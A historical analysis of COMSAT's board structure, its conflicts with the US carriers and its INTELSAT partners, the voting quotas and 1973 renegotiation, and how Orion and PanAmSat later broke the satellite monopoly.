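It was unclear whom the presidential directors were supposed to serve. In 1962 the Attorney General advised that they and the incorporators held private offices, even though the President appointed them by the procedure the Constitution lays down for federal officers. He based his conclusion on the kind of office Congress had created, because he thought the appointment procedure did not settle the matter. Whether a court would agree is a separate constitutional question. Schrader also found some indication in the congressional debates that these directors were to be fiduciaries of the corporation, legally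 bound to put its interests first.

This creates a problem if the seats existed to represent the government, as Loevinger had intended. A satellite link to a poor country, for example, might lose money but help American foreign policy. A representative of the government should vote for it, but a fiduciary of COMSAT should do so only if he honestly believes it is good for the company. He might argue that it is, because Congress could rewrite the company's charter if COMSAT neglected its public purposes. That argument is reasonable, but the other twelve directors could also make it, so it doesn't give the President's appointees a distinct role.

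The Act did little to help the three directors act for the government. Its provisions on the board gave them no staff and no duty to report to the President, and did not expressly allow him to instruct or remove them. The Act required COMSAT and the FCC, but not the directors, to send Congress annual reports.

Westfall thought the whole board was useless and approved whatever the managers wanted. He could not remember Meany ever commenting in a meeting. In his account, Donner worried about the wording of the quarterly reports and probably did some good work on the pension plan. Westfall didn't blame the directors, because they were not experts in communications and had little basis for questioning the managers.

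Westfall had fought COMSAT's managers for years, so he is not a neutral witness, and Meany had died by the time Westfall spoke. Breslow and McConnell remembered a board that was more involved in the business than most. Breslow said that until about 1978 the board had to approve every expenditure above $100,000, including routine equipment for ground stations. Westfall said that nobody questioned the managers' spending charts unless he did. These accounts are compatible, since a board can approve many purchases without challenging any of them.

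Breslow also said that the board worked by consensus and that managers tried to settle a director's concerns before a vote. If so, a director could have influenced decisions without speaking up in meetings, and Meany's silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Westfall himself remembered the board resisting once, when it refused to let COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, promote an executive.

It is not clear that any President ever told these directors how to vote. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks to Members of the Communications Satellite Corporation Board*, praised private ownership and initiative, but he was speaking to the incorporators a month before the first presidential directors took their seats. Presidents also had easier ways to influence COMSAT. At the end of the 1960s, the company and the carriers took a dispute over COMSAT's role to Clay Whitehead, a White House aide.

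Later Presidents used the seats partly to represent particular interests. The White House (1975) announced that Donner would serve another term and that Meany, who had left in 1972, would return. After Meany died, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue* (Carter, 1980) announced the choice of the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, Meany's former assistant. Labor had in effect acquired a seat, although the Act never mentioned one. The White House (1987) renominated a different kind of director, Michael McManus, a former assistant to President Reagan who had since become an executive at Pfizer. McManus would have known the President's views better than most directors, but that is not evidence that he acted on them.

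Loevinger, who believed he had suggested the presidential seats, was skeptical of them by 1985. He said he had probably expected the President's appointees to temper the influence of directors with money at stake. But he had come to believe that no institutional arrangement could protect a particular interest indefinitely, since nobody can predict whom future Presidents will choose or what those people will decide. COMSAT's experience gives his view a good deal of support, because the three presidential directors had too few votes to stop anything, had an uncertain duty to the public, and relied on managers for information.

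Defenders of presidential directors usually say that they make a company legitimate and keep the government informed. Westfall accepted the first claim, since he thought a government-sponsored company needed well-known names on its board for political reasons and that these directors had met that need. But investors bought their shares three months before the presidential directors joined, so their confidence must have come mostly from the incorporators' names. The appointments also created a problem abroad. Levin recorded doubts about whether the United States could disclaim responsibility for the company's actions when the President had chosen three of its directors.

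The claim about information is weaker, because the government already had other sources. The State Department received notice of foreign negotiations, the FCC saw the accounts, and Congress received annual reports. The presidential directors would have added something only if they had found out and passed on what the managers left out, and if Westfall's description is even roughly right, they seldom asked.

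### Owners, customers and competitors

COMSAT also needed legitimacy in Europe, and AT&T supplied it. Government agencies ran most European telephone systems and were unsure whether to deal with a new private company. Marks remembered that Harold Botkin of AT&T, who had worked with these agencies for decades, introduced COMSAT's leaders to them. AT&T told the Europeans that it supported satellites and intended to use them. Westfall gave AT&T almost all the credit for COMSAT's success abroad and dismissed the State Department's support as worthless.

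AT&T also gave COMSAT its first reliable business. COMSAT had satellites but no customers of its own, and Welch persuaded AT&T to split overseas traffic evenly between satellites and cables. Westfall considered this COMSAT's most important achievement of those years. He thought AT&T would have won if it had fought COMSAT at the FCC. He believed AT&T cooperated because it had a monopoly to defend at home and did not want the public to see it opposing satellites.

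The carriers were therefore COMSAT's largest owners and customers, and because they owned undersea cables, they were also its competitors. ITT, for example, owned about 10.5 percent of COMSAT. If COMSAT took over an ITT customer, ITT would get back only about ten cents through its shares for each dollar of profit it lost to COMSAT. An owner in that position had good reason to want COMSAT to be useful, but not to grow at the owner's expense. Westfall said there was "no question" that the carriers had a conflict of interest.

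COMSAT had two ways of dealing with the carrier directors' conflicts of interest. A committee of the board examined contracts with AT&T and other affiliated companies to make sure they were fair to COMSAT. On wider questions, the carrier directors stayed out of the decision. Westfall said that he and the others left whenever the discussion came near a conflict. Charyk recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph V. Charyk* (1986) that they abstained when the board discussed how COMSAT should enter the domestic satellite business.

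AT&T still had influence after its directors left the room. Charyk said the remaining directors wanted to move delicately because AT&T was COMSAT's biggest international customer. He denied that AT&T's board seats had shaped the agreement the two companies eventually made. His denial is believable, since AT&T would have been just as important a customer without the seats. Its influence also had limits. The incorporators chose geostationary orbit even though AT&T's engineers had pressed them to choose medium orbit.

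The abstentions also deprived the board of advice from some of the directors who knew most about the business. As a director, Westfall had not examined the operating budget for the ground stations, in which ITT had a share, because of his conflict of interest. After leaving the board, he refused on ITT's behalf to approve it. He and COMSAT's chief operating officer then toured the stations. In Puerto Rico they found an antenna fitted with de-icing equipment, which Westfall guessed had cost a quarter of a million dollars, although he said the temperature there never fell below 60°F (16°C). They also found too many staff, and COMSAT cut the number.

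Marks thought the carrier directors were always helpful and never obstructed the company, but he left the board in 1965, before some of the worst disputes. One concerned Latin America, where ITT, a part-owner of COMSAT, ran telephone and telegraph services in several countries. John Johnson, who led COMSAT's international work, encouraged governments there to build their own ground stations, and so was helping to push ITT out of its own markets. Westfall said that in Peru, where ITT handled the international traffic, Johnson did this without consulting ITT.

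### Whom could COMSAT serve?

The biggest conflict was over whether COMSAT could sell circuits directly to end users. The Act allowed it to supply channels to carriers and "other authorized entities", and to contract with "authorized users, including the United States Government". COMSAT wanted to lease thirty circuits directly to the federal government, but the carriers argued that Congress had meant COMSAT to be a wholesaler that sold to them.

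ITT argued that it would be unfair to let COMSAT sell to ITT's customers. COMSAT had the satellite monopoly, so ITT could not launch its own satellite and would have to compete against the company that rented it circuits. ITT had already been in a similar position with AT&T. Westfall said that AT&T had charged ITT $100,000 a year for a cable channel that cost $200,000 in total, and had recovered the cost in two years. COMSAT also had a reasonable argument, that it would depend on its own competitors for traffic as long as it could sell only to carriers.

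The FCC first seemed willing to let COMSAT provide some direct service, but in 1966 it largely sided with the carriers and limited COMSAT mainly to wholesale business. Some exceptions for the government remained. A covering memorandum by Clark (1969) shows that the White House telecommunications office wrote to the FCC in August 1969 about COMSAT's request to continue contracting directly with NASA.

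The decision protected the carriers from a competitor they could not match. It also left callers dependent on the carriers to pass on any savings from satellites.

At the end of the 1960s, COMSAT tried to take over the carriers' overseas facilities. Westfall circulated a letter in Washington arguing that Congress had never intended such a takeover. AT&T eventually sided with ITT, and the White House dropped the idea.

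### How the carriers left

Westfall disliked sitting on COMSAT's board while telling the FCC that the company was exceeding its charter. He also thought the seats were worthless, because ITT had no say on the questions that mattered to it and he could talk to COMSAT's managers just as easily from outside. ITT had bought its shares at $20 because it did not know what would become of satellites. It sold them in two stages in the late 1960s, the second at around $60.

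These sales revealed a flaw in the Act, which let the carriers keep electing six directors however few shares they owned. In March 1969, at COMSAT's request, Congress tied the number of directors they elected to the number of shares they held. The last column of the table assumes that all fifteen directors vote and that eight votes are enough.

| Carriers' share of voting stock | Carrier directors | Public directors | Presidential directors | Could the public directors win alone? |
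|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or more | 6 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 40% to under 45% | 5 | 7 | 3 | No |
| 35% to under 40% | 4 | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| 25% to under 35% | 3 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| 15% to under 25% | 2 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| 8% to under 15% | 1 | 11 | 3 | Yes |
| Under 8% | 0 | 12 | 3 | Yes |

The amendment left the number of presidential directors at three but greatly reduced their potential power. Once the carriers' share fell below 40 percent, the public directors had a majority on their own, and the President's appointees no longer held the deciding votes, even on paper. Breslow thought the carriers fell to four seats soon after the change, which would have given the public directors their majority immediately.

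AT&T remained a COMSAT shareholder longer than the other carriers. Westfall thought that AT&T's domestic monopoly obliged it to support COMSAT in public. In late 1972 the FCC decided that AT&T would have to sell its COMSAT shares if it wanted to do more in domestic satellites than lease capacity from COMSAT. McConnell believed that AT&T would not have sold without this pressure, whereas the other carriers had sold simply to take their profits.

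AT&T decided early in 1973 to leave COMSAT and sold its shares in June. At the annual meeting in May, it was due to elect three directors who would serve for a year after it left. AT&T asked COMSAT's managers, who already proposed the public directors, to suggest candidates for its seats too, and it nominated the people they suggested. COMSAT also hired James Dingman, a retired AT&T vice chairman who had served on COMSAT's board, as a consultant.

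## Could COMSAT serve both its shareholders and INTELSAT?

COMSAT served both for several years, but it sometimes favored its shareholders at the expense of its foreign partners, who eventually took away its control. INTELSAT, the international organization that owned the satellites, relied on COMSAT for most of its capital and all of its day-to-day management. The resulting conflicts continued after the carriers left in 1973 because they came from COMSAT's own position inside INTELSAT.

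### How the 1964 agreements worked

The US government first thought that COMSAT might make a separate deal with each foreign country. But the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization, according to *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, a memoir and history by Pelton, a former COMSAT employee. This led to two agreements, both opened for signature on August 20, 1964. Governments signed the main one. Each government also either signed the Special Agreement, which covered money and contracts, or named a telecommunications body to sign it. The signatories of the Special Agreement invested and voted in INTELSAT. France signed for itself, Britain named its Postmaster General, and the United States named COMSAT.

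Each signatory had a quota, the percentage of the satellites that it paid for and owned. It had one vote per percentage point on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, INTELSAT's governing body. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, which raised the US share because of calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico, according to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). After that, the quotas did not follow actual use of the satellites.

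The signatories expected to spend $200 million, including $122 million from COMSAT. Satellite users paid a charge that covered running costs, repaid the capital and gave the owners a return on it. The owners shared the return in proportion to their quotas.

The original US quota was 61 percent. The annex to the Special Agreement, in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists it as 61.0, and the annex's nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100. MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1 percent. The difference matters because the agreement reserved up to 17 percent for new members and cut everyone else's quota proportionally to make room, so the United States could be left with as little as 83 percent of its original quota. That is 50.6 percent if it started with 61.0, but only 49.9 percent if it started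 with 60.1. MacAskill and Hadshar also say that the US share could never fall below 50.5 percent, which is inconsistent with their starting figure.

| Signatories | Original quota (%) | Quota if new members took all 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European signatories | 9.9 | 8.2 |
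| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so COMSAT could win them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including satellite design, budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. COMSAT had 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had only 39, so none of them could pass without COMSAT. But COMSAT also needed 12.5 votes from other members, and Canada, Australia and Japan could not supply that many without at least one European country.

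The Europeans had limited power to block decisions. Opponents of an important decision needed more than 26.5 votes to stop it, and Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6. For some decisions about the first satellites, the number of votes COMSAT needed beyond its own fell to 8.5 if the Committee had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support COMSAT could overrule a united Europe. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

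The United States could veto important decisions even without a majority of the votes. If the US quota was *u* percent, the other members had 100 − *u* votes and needed *u* + 12.5 to approve such a decision without US support, which was impossible until *u* fell to 43.75. The benefit of staying above 50 percent was control of ordinary decisions.

MacAskill and Hadshar report that the Committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This is weak evidence that members were content, because voting against COMSAT was usually pointless.

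### Investor and manager

COMSAT was INTELSAT's largest investor and voter, managed the system, and sold INTELSAT's capacity in the United States. Each pair of these three roles caused trouble.

As manager, COMSAT drew up the budget, recommended satellite designs and chose contractors. The Committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but COMSAT held most of the votes and its vice president, John Johnson, was the Committee's chairman. In *Interview with Richard Colino* (Seavey, 1985), Colino, Johnson's deputy on the Committee, said COMSAT's engineers and buyers would come in and announce what they had already done. He thought they could have invited objections first, at little risk, because COMSAT had a veto anyway. He and Johnson proposed letting the members elect their own chairman. Leo Welch, COMSAT's chairman, refused. His successor agreed about two years later, but by then the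 members were already preparing to renegotiate.

The other members accused COMSAT of giving unnecessary work to its own research center, COMSAT Labs, and charging INTELSAT for it. Colino said they were right. At the original quotas, the partners would have paid 39 cents of every dollar spent this way, while COMSAT kept the laboratory. By 1985 Colino was head of INTELSAT and often at odds with COMSAT, so he had a motive to criticize it. But he was admitting to misconduct by a company where he had been an officer, which makes his account more credible.

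Pelton says that Europeans saw INTELSAT as a way to build up their aerospace and telecommunications companies. But the agreement required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among the members in proportion to their quotas only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American companies were well ahead, so European companies could expect little work at first. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft before the agreements existed, and the partners had to accept that contract and pay their share. European companies later won contracts for ground stations and satellite parts.

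COMSAT's interest as an investor and its duty as INTELSAT's manager both favored the cheapest reliable supplier. Its INTELSAT partners wanted something else from their investment, and COMSAT had little reason to provide it.

The two roles also competed inside the company. Colino believed that COMSAT made its money as an investor and should concentrate on INTELSAT's prices and growth. Many of his colleagues were engineers who cared more about COMSAT's job as INTELSAT's manager. By 1973 Colino was COMSAT's representative on INTELSAT's new board and reported to George Sampson, who ran the company's international business. Colino said that Sampson offered to remove him if it would persuade the other members to accept the manager's recommendations. If this is accurate, Sampson was willing to put COMSAT's role as manager ahead of representing its shareholders' investment.

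### Manager and American seller

The worst accusation concerned INTELSAT IV, a series of satellites that COMSAT bought for INTELSAT. The partners suspected, and COMSAT denied, that COMSAT had designed the series so that it could also serve as the basis for COMSTAR, COMSAT's own domestic satellite system, which it leased entirely to AT&T.

Colino said the denial was false. By his account, INTELSAT paid too much for INTELSAT IV, and COMSAT got a lower price on COMSTAR as a result. Even at its original quota, COMSAT would have paid only 61 cents of each extra dollar INTELSAT spent, but it kept every dollar it saved on COMSTAR. It could therefore profit from a deal that was bad for INTELSAT as a whole. The partners were hard to fool because they were talking to Hughes directly.

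This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't include the contract prices that would show how large the subsidy was. Still, the arrangement would have tempted any manager that owned part of one project and all of another.

### Investor and American seller

As an investor, COMSAT wanted calls to go by satellite, but it depended on sales to AT&T, which also owned cables. This conflict became acute in the late 1960s, when AT&T asked the FCC to approve TAT-5, a new transatlantic cable. David Acheson, COMSAT's general counsel, recalled in *Interview with David C. Acheson* (Seavey, 1985) that the company's lawyers decided COMSAT should oppose the cable, but had to persuade its president, Joseph Charyk, and its chairman, Jim McCormack. Both worried that AT&T would retaliate by refusing to lease COMSAT's domestic satellites.

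Acheson said that AT&T was urging European telephone authorities to fill their cables before using satellites. Some other INTELSAT members also had divided interests. The British Post Office, for example, was investing in cables with AT&T while Britain held INTELSAT's second-largest quota.

COMSAT could also profit at INTELSAT's expense by negotiating a low price for capacity. In 1973–74 Colino arranged to lease an INTELSAT transponder, the part of a satellite that receives and resends signals, to carry calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii. COMSAT paid for 600 circuits but ran more than 1,200 through the transponder and charged its customers full price. Colino had to step aside as COMSAT's representative on INTELSAT's board because he was negotiating with INTELSAT as a customer. This was a sensible safeguard, and much better than the secrecy around INTELSAT IV.

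Sampson then decided to give up the arrangement and let AT&T carry the traffic on the COMSTAR satellites it was leasing. Colino objected that COMSAT would earn nothing extra from those calls. According to Colino, Sampson replied that AT&T was a friend. COMSAT's shareholders and INTELSAT both lost revenue.

### How the US government instructed COMSAT

The 1964 agreement left each government's relationship with its signatory to domestic law. For COMSAT that meant the 1962 Act, which gave the State Department only an advisory role in the company's business negotiations. France was its own signatory and could vote according to its foreign policy, but the US government could vote on the Committee only through COMSAT.

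The government had much more control while it was negotiating the agreements. A committee of officials reviewed every meeting with COMSAT and approved the US positions. Colino, then at the FCC, was its executive secretary. A State Department official led every delegation. COMSAT wanted purely commercial agreements with foreign telephone authorities, and Welch told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he did not want politics involved. Rusk answered that the decision belonged to the President.

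COMSAT got the manager's job on the terms it wanted. Colino remembered senior officials who thought the company was asking for too much but let it have its way, expecting it to lose more later. Both sides wanted the veto, the government because it thought a veto would allow quick decisions.

The government could not count on the votes of COMSAT's board even when its members were presidential appointees. In June 1964, after negotiators had initialed the agreements, some directors wanted to postpone them until the shareholders had elected a board, and the agreements almost failed. Colino was not at the meeting, but he heard that the government used National Guard planes to gather enough directors for a vote, and that Welch said he and Charyk would resign unless the board approved.

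After INTELSAT began operating, COMSAT prepared its positions for the Committee largely by itself. Colino's job when he joined the company in March 1965 was to coordinate them. According to Pelton, the State Department, the FCC and, later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised COMSAT on national policy. Officials became more active again for the renegotiation. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a collection of conference papers, contains US positions on finance, procurement, inventions and other subjects.

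Government instruction therefore worked fairly well when there was a treaty to negotiate and a delegation to lead. It did much less to control COMSAT's everyday behavior, which was what angered the partners. In Colino's account of the late 1960s, he and Johnson repeatedly asked for concessions to the other members, and COMSAT's executives overruled them. Government officials hardly appear in this part of the account.

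The opposite problem appeared in the 1980s, when the US government and INTELSAT disagreed about private competitors. Colino complained that COMSAT was staying quiet in the hope that the government would leave it alone, when as a signatory it should have been defending INTELSAT.

### What the system achieved

In April 1965 INTELSAT launched Early Bird, which could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel. In 1963 the US government had pressed AT&T and the European telephone authorities to commit to 150 circuits, but they used only 60. NASA then brought unexpected business because it needed communications for the Gemini and Apollo missions. INTELSAT built its second series of satellites to meet this demand, and Colino said the revenue paid for half the system.

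The 1964 agreement set a target of basic global coverage by late 1967. INTELSAT achieved that coverage in 1969 with its third series of satellites, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Some of those satellites failed. Acheson suspected that engineers had underestimated how much the antenna's bearings would expand and contract as they moved in and out of sunlight, but he called this speculation and said the company never fully explained the failures.

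A delay of about two years was not bad for a new kind of system. The Soviet Union's rival, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and remained small, and INTELSAT kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. INTELSAT's membership also grew quickly, reaching about 110 countries by 1985. The Philippines joined in November 1966 through the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation, according to *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964).

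COMSAT (1978) claimed in an anniversary booklet that it had more than fulfilled its responsibilities under the 1962 Act. The claim is fair for building the system, but the Act also required COMSAT to cooperate with other countries, and by the late 1960s that cooperation was going badly.

### Why the other members wanted a new agreement

In 1968 the consulting firm Booz-Allen studied INTELSAT's management at the request of Committee members. Johnson authorized the study because he expected it to support his argument within COMSAT for making concessions. The study found that Committee members felt bullied and ignored, and that the situation could become explosive. Colino called this completely accurate.

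The members had other reasons too. They had accepted American control in 1964 partly because they were promised a renegotiation. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. The Europeans also wanted INTELSAT to be a legal body with its own staff, instead of a partnership that one member ran.

COMSAT's conduct explains both demands better than Acheson's more cynical theory that foreign officials wanted a large international bureaucracy so they could give their friends well-paid, tax-free jobs. That may have been true of some of them, but it does not explain why they also wanted to limit the American vote.

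COMSAT would probably have lost control of INTELSAT eventually even if it had behaved well. Acheson argued that it could not keep running INTELSAT once the American share of traffic had fallen. But COMSAT made it harder for its partners to trust any arrangement that left it in charge. Colino said that the complaints were about lying and cheating, not the quality of its engineering.

### The negotiations of 1969–1971

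The interim agreement called for a conference in 1969 and a permanent system by January 1970, but it kept the existing rules in force until new ones took effect. COMSAT therefore gained from delay, and its partners had no easy way to force a decision.

The conference met in Washington from February 24 to March 21, 1969, and again for about a month in early 1970. Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The members agreed on a text in May 1971 and opened it for signature that August. It took effect in February 1973, three years late.

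Colino said that COMSAT "stupidly" fought to keep the manager's job when it had no chance of keeping much of it. He and Johnson thought votes on the new board mattered more. About a month before the signing, Charyk reopened the question of the manager, which the negotiators had settled a year and a half earlier. Colino also wanted to hold out, but over a proposed Assembly of Parties, a meeting of governments that he thought would bring in too much politics. Joseph McConnell, by then COMSAT's chairman, decided that the company had done well enough, noting that the negotiators had already won it extra years of control.

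### What changed in 1973

The permanent arrangements kept the basic division into two agreements. Governments signed the main one, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), and they or the bodies they named signed a separate Operating Agreement. According to COMSAT's history of its first ten years, 54 nations approved the arrangements. A Board of Governors replaced the interim committee.

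The new rules capped the US vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, so COMSAT could no longer win an ordinary vote alone. Under the 1964 formula, a 40 percent share would also have been too small for a veto on important decisions, since the other members would have had 60 votes and needed only 52.5. The agreements also linked investment to actual use, an idea that Colino's staff had proposed in 1966. As satellites connected more countries, the American share of traffic fell, and by 1985 COMSAT had about 22 percent of the vote, well below the cap.

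COMSAT gradually lost its job as INTELSAT's manager. INTELSAT first appointed a secretary general, who had to rely on COMSAT for technical and operational services under contract. Colino negotiated a 14 percent return on the assets COMSAT used, plus a fee of $800,000 a year, though Charyk had told him he could settle for $200,000. In 1976 INTELSAT appointed a director general with full executive authority, and the transfer of management was complete by 1979. COMSAT still did engineering work for INTELSAT until 1982. The partners were evidently willing to pay for COMSAT's expertise as long as the company worked for them.

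The new agreements also created a procedure for members to set up separate satellite systems. The preamble to the interim agreements had called for a single global system, but none of the articles explicitly banned others, so MacAskill and Hadshar overstate the text when they say it disallowed regional systems. The United States wanted to preserve the single system, while other members wanted room for regional ones. The compromise kept the language of a single system but gave members a recognized way to build another. By 1985, the proposals for separate systems that INTELSAT was fighting came from the United States.

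## How did competitors break the satellite monopoly?

American companies broke the satellite monopoly first at home and later abroad. The 1962 Act had not settled who could own satellites for domestic service, so the FCC could open that market without asking other countries, and did so in 1972. International service was harder to open because INTELSAT's members had agreed by treaty to review rival systems, and many of the national telephone authorities that owned INTELSAT also decided who could transmit to their countries. A private satellite began competing with INTELSAT in 1988, but fiber-optic cables did more to end INTELSAT's hold on telephone calls.

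### Who should run domestic satellites?

In October 1969 Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, proposed that the television networks build their own satellite system. AT&T carried their programs across the country on cables and microwave links, and it wanted to raise its charges by about $20 million a year, or nearly 44 percent. The heads of NBC and ABC supported Stanton.

COMSAT wanted the business for itself. Whitehead and Morris (1969), a file of White House letters and press cuttings, shows how quickly the company reacted. COMSAT had sent a confidential plan for a domestic system to Clay Whitehead, who was running a White House study of the subject. When COMSAT's chairman, James McCormack, learned what Stanton was about to say, he got Whitehead's permission to show the plan to the networks. COMSAT offered fourteen television channels and said it had the money to start immediately. The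 networks would avoid an investment that Stanton had estimated at about $100 million, and he admitted that this was appealing.

The plan would also have let COMSAT sell directly to users, which the FCC had largely stopped it from doing internationally in 1966. COMSAT would have replaced AT&T as the main carrier of network television, even though AT&T still owned more than a fifth of COMSAT. Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's president, also argued that moving domestic traffic to a domestic system would reduce the American share of INTELSAT, which other members thought was too large.

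AT&T surprised people in the industry by saying that it had no immediate interest in building a domestic satellite system and that it would be "wise public policy" to let anybody apply. The company had its own reasons for this position. One of its officials explained that the lines it leased wholesale to the networks might earn more from individual customers, and AT&T was also trying to deal with complaints about its ordinary telephone service.

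Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska told President Nixon that COMSAT, as chartered, could not be both an international agent and a responsive domestic supplier. He accused the company of undermining plans for satellite service in Alaska by quoting high costs. COMSAT had described several systems for the state at $10–20 million a year. McCormack rejected the charge completely and said that COMSAT had also discussed cheaper systems.

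In January 1970 the White House advised the FCC to let any qualified applicant build a domestic satellite system, because it saw no natural monopoly that would justify picking one owner in advance. The FCC adopted a similar open-entry policy in 1972.

In *Lost in Space*, a 1990 economic critique, Hahn and Kroszner applied the natural-monopoly argument only to a single satellite. Once demand fills that satellite, someone has to launch another anyway, and a different company can own it if the equipment is compatible. Early-1960s forecasts of idle capacity therefore justified a single system only until traffic filled that capacity.

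Even with open entry, the FCC had to decide what to do about COMSAT and AT&T. It made COMSAT choose between leasing satellites to AT&T and serving everyone else. Otherwise, COMSAT could have used guaranteed revenue from AT&T to cover much of its cost before competing for other customers, and a new company could not have matched its prices.

COMSAT took AT&T's business and began launching the COMSTAR satellites for it in 1976. This provided safe income but left COMSTAR dependent on one customer. By 1985 AT&T was preparing to launch its own satellites, according to *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985). COMSAT's attempts to find other customers had mixed results. It started networks for NBC and Holiday Inn and ran Marisat, a system for ships. But it spent heavily on a plan to broadcast television directly to homes, then put the plan on hold. It also lost a substantial sum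 on Satellite Business Systems before selling its stake to its partners.

The domestic policy worked well for customers. Hahn and Kroszner counted more than half a dozen satellite systems and said a private business line by satellite from New York to Los Angeles could cost less than a third as much as one from New York to London. That comparison overstates the effect of satellite competition, because a foreign telephone monopoly controlled one end of the London line. Still, several companies had shown they could run satellites profitably enough to stay in business, which made INTELSAT's monopoly harder to defend.

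### Orion and PanAmSat apply

On March 11, 1983, the Orion Satellite Corporation asked the FCC for permission to launch a transatlantic satellite service. Orion had no satellites and no known customers. Its founders were a former FCC lawyer and a former congressional staff member. Cowhey and Aronson thought the company's main asset was knowing how Washington worked.

Orion planned to sell or lease transponders to large companies for their internal communications. It would not connect calls between members of the public. It therefore argued that it offered a specialized service, outside the treaty's rule that other public systems must avoid "significant economic harm" to INTELSAT. It also claimed it would create new traffic instead of taking existing traffic.

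INTELSAT replied that any commercial service was public under the treaty, and that private and public traffic would mix anyway. A bank's office switchboard in New York could take a call from its London branch over an Orion circuit and pass it to a customer over the local telephone network. This objection was strong because the equipment to do it already existed. INTELSAT also had plenty of spare capacity because new satellites and cables had arrived during a recession. Its circuits were on average only about half used from 1981 to 1983.

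Four more companies applied within fifteen months, according to the FCC. The last was Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), owned by Reynold Anselmo, which applied on May 31, 1984, and planned to serve Latin America.

INTELSAT's members reacted before the United States had decided what to do. In October 1983 their governments voted unanimously against Orion's plan. In April 1984 the signatories unanimously resolved not to enter into arrangements that might help separate systems get started. COMSAT voted for the resolution but, on the State Department's instructions, also presented a statement that the United States favored separate systems. In the federal court opinion *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp*, Keenan (1996) treats the resolution as a response to President Reagan's decision to allow competition, but Reagan announced that decision seven months later. The members were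 more likely reacting to the pending applications.

### What Reagan allowed

The main departments in Washington agreed fairly quickly that competition was a good idea. The Defense Department and the CIA wanted only assurances about military communications. The State and Commerce Departments disagreed about whether INTELSAT should be free to respond by cutting prices on individual routes. Commerce thought efficient prices mattered more than the success of any new company. State worried that INTELSAT would use profits from other services to undercut Orion.

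On November 28, 1984, Reagan (1984), in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, declared that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". The determination was two paragraphs long and promised to consult INTELSAT. The Secretaries of State and Commerce supplied the conditions in a letter to the FCC on the same day:

- New systems could sell or lease capacity only for communications that did not connect to public switched networks, such as the telephone and telex networks, except in emergencies.
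- At least one foreign authority had to authorize each system and join the United States in consulting INTELSAT about technical compatibility and economic harm.

Congress wrote these conditions into law in 1985 (U.S. Code, 2011). An earlier House proposal would have made INTELSAT's findings binding on the United States, but the House removed that provision before passing the bill.

In its July 1985 order, the FCC said the ban on public connections was meant to protect INTELSAT's core telephone revenue. A company that connected a private satellite circuit to its office switchboard had to set the switchboard to block calls to the public network, and a corporate official had to swear that this had been done. Agreements with foreign telephone authorities had to contain the same ban. FCC commissioner Quello (1985), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, still doubted that the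 restrictions would be enough.

The treaty did not define "significant economic harm," so the FCC also had to define it, which it did using INTELSAT's expected return on investment. If INTELSAT could still earn as much as investors would get from comparable investments, it suffered no harm. If it would earn less than that but at least the risk-free rate, the harm was not significant. The harm was significant only if the expected return fell below the risk-free rate.

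INTELSAT was much stricter with private companies than with regional systems run by its own members. According to Hahn and Kroszner, it roughly assumed that every circuit on a private satellite would mean one fewer circuit on its own, which ruled out the possibility that lower prices or new services could attract new traffic. When Europe's telephone authorities wanted to launch their own satellites, they said they would otherwise not use satellites at all, and INTELSAT apparently accepted that it would lose no traffic. Its officials defended the decision by saying that there was little European traffic.

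### How PanAmSat got into orbit

In September 1985 the FCC gave PanAmSat preliminary approval for a system covering the Western Hemisphere. PanAmSat could build a satellite, but it could not launch until it had a foreign partner and the United States had finished consulting INTELSAT.

Finding a partner was harder. A satellite company needs a country's permission to deliver signals there, known as "landing rights", and usually had to get it from or through the national telephone authority, which was normally an INTELSAT signatory. PanAmSat was therefore asking INTELSAT's owners to admit a competitor when they had already resolved not to, a resolution they reaffirmed in 1985 and 1986. Some countries' rules made landing rights impossible to get.

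But the American conditions required only one foreign authority to agree, so the signatories could keep PanAmSat out only if all of them refused. By September 1987 PanAmSat had satisfied the FCC, which gave final approval for its first satellite, PAS-1. The satellite launched in June 1988, four years after PanAmSat applied, and became the first international commercial communications satellite outside INTELSAT.

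By 1991 INTELSAT had also cleared PanAmSat for international service to Britain, West Germany, Ireland and several countries in Central and South America. Tech Monitor reported early contracts to link a Citibank data center in Florida with branches in Haiti, Trinidad, Jamaica and Panama.

Orion did worse, although it had applied first. In July 1989 INTELSAT found that Orion's transatlantic system would cause significant economic harm. It let the project go ahead only after the United States and Britain promised that Orion would offer only the limited services it had already requested. The difference is understandable because the Atlantic region had about two-thirds of INTELSAT's circuits, so Orion threatened a much more important source of revenue than the other company did.

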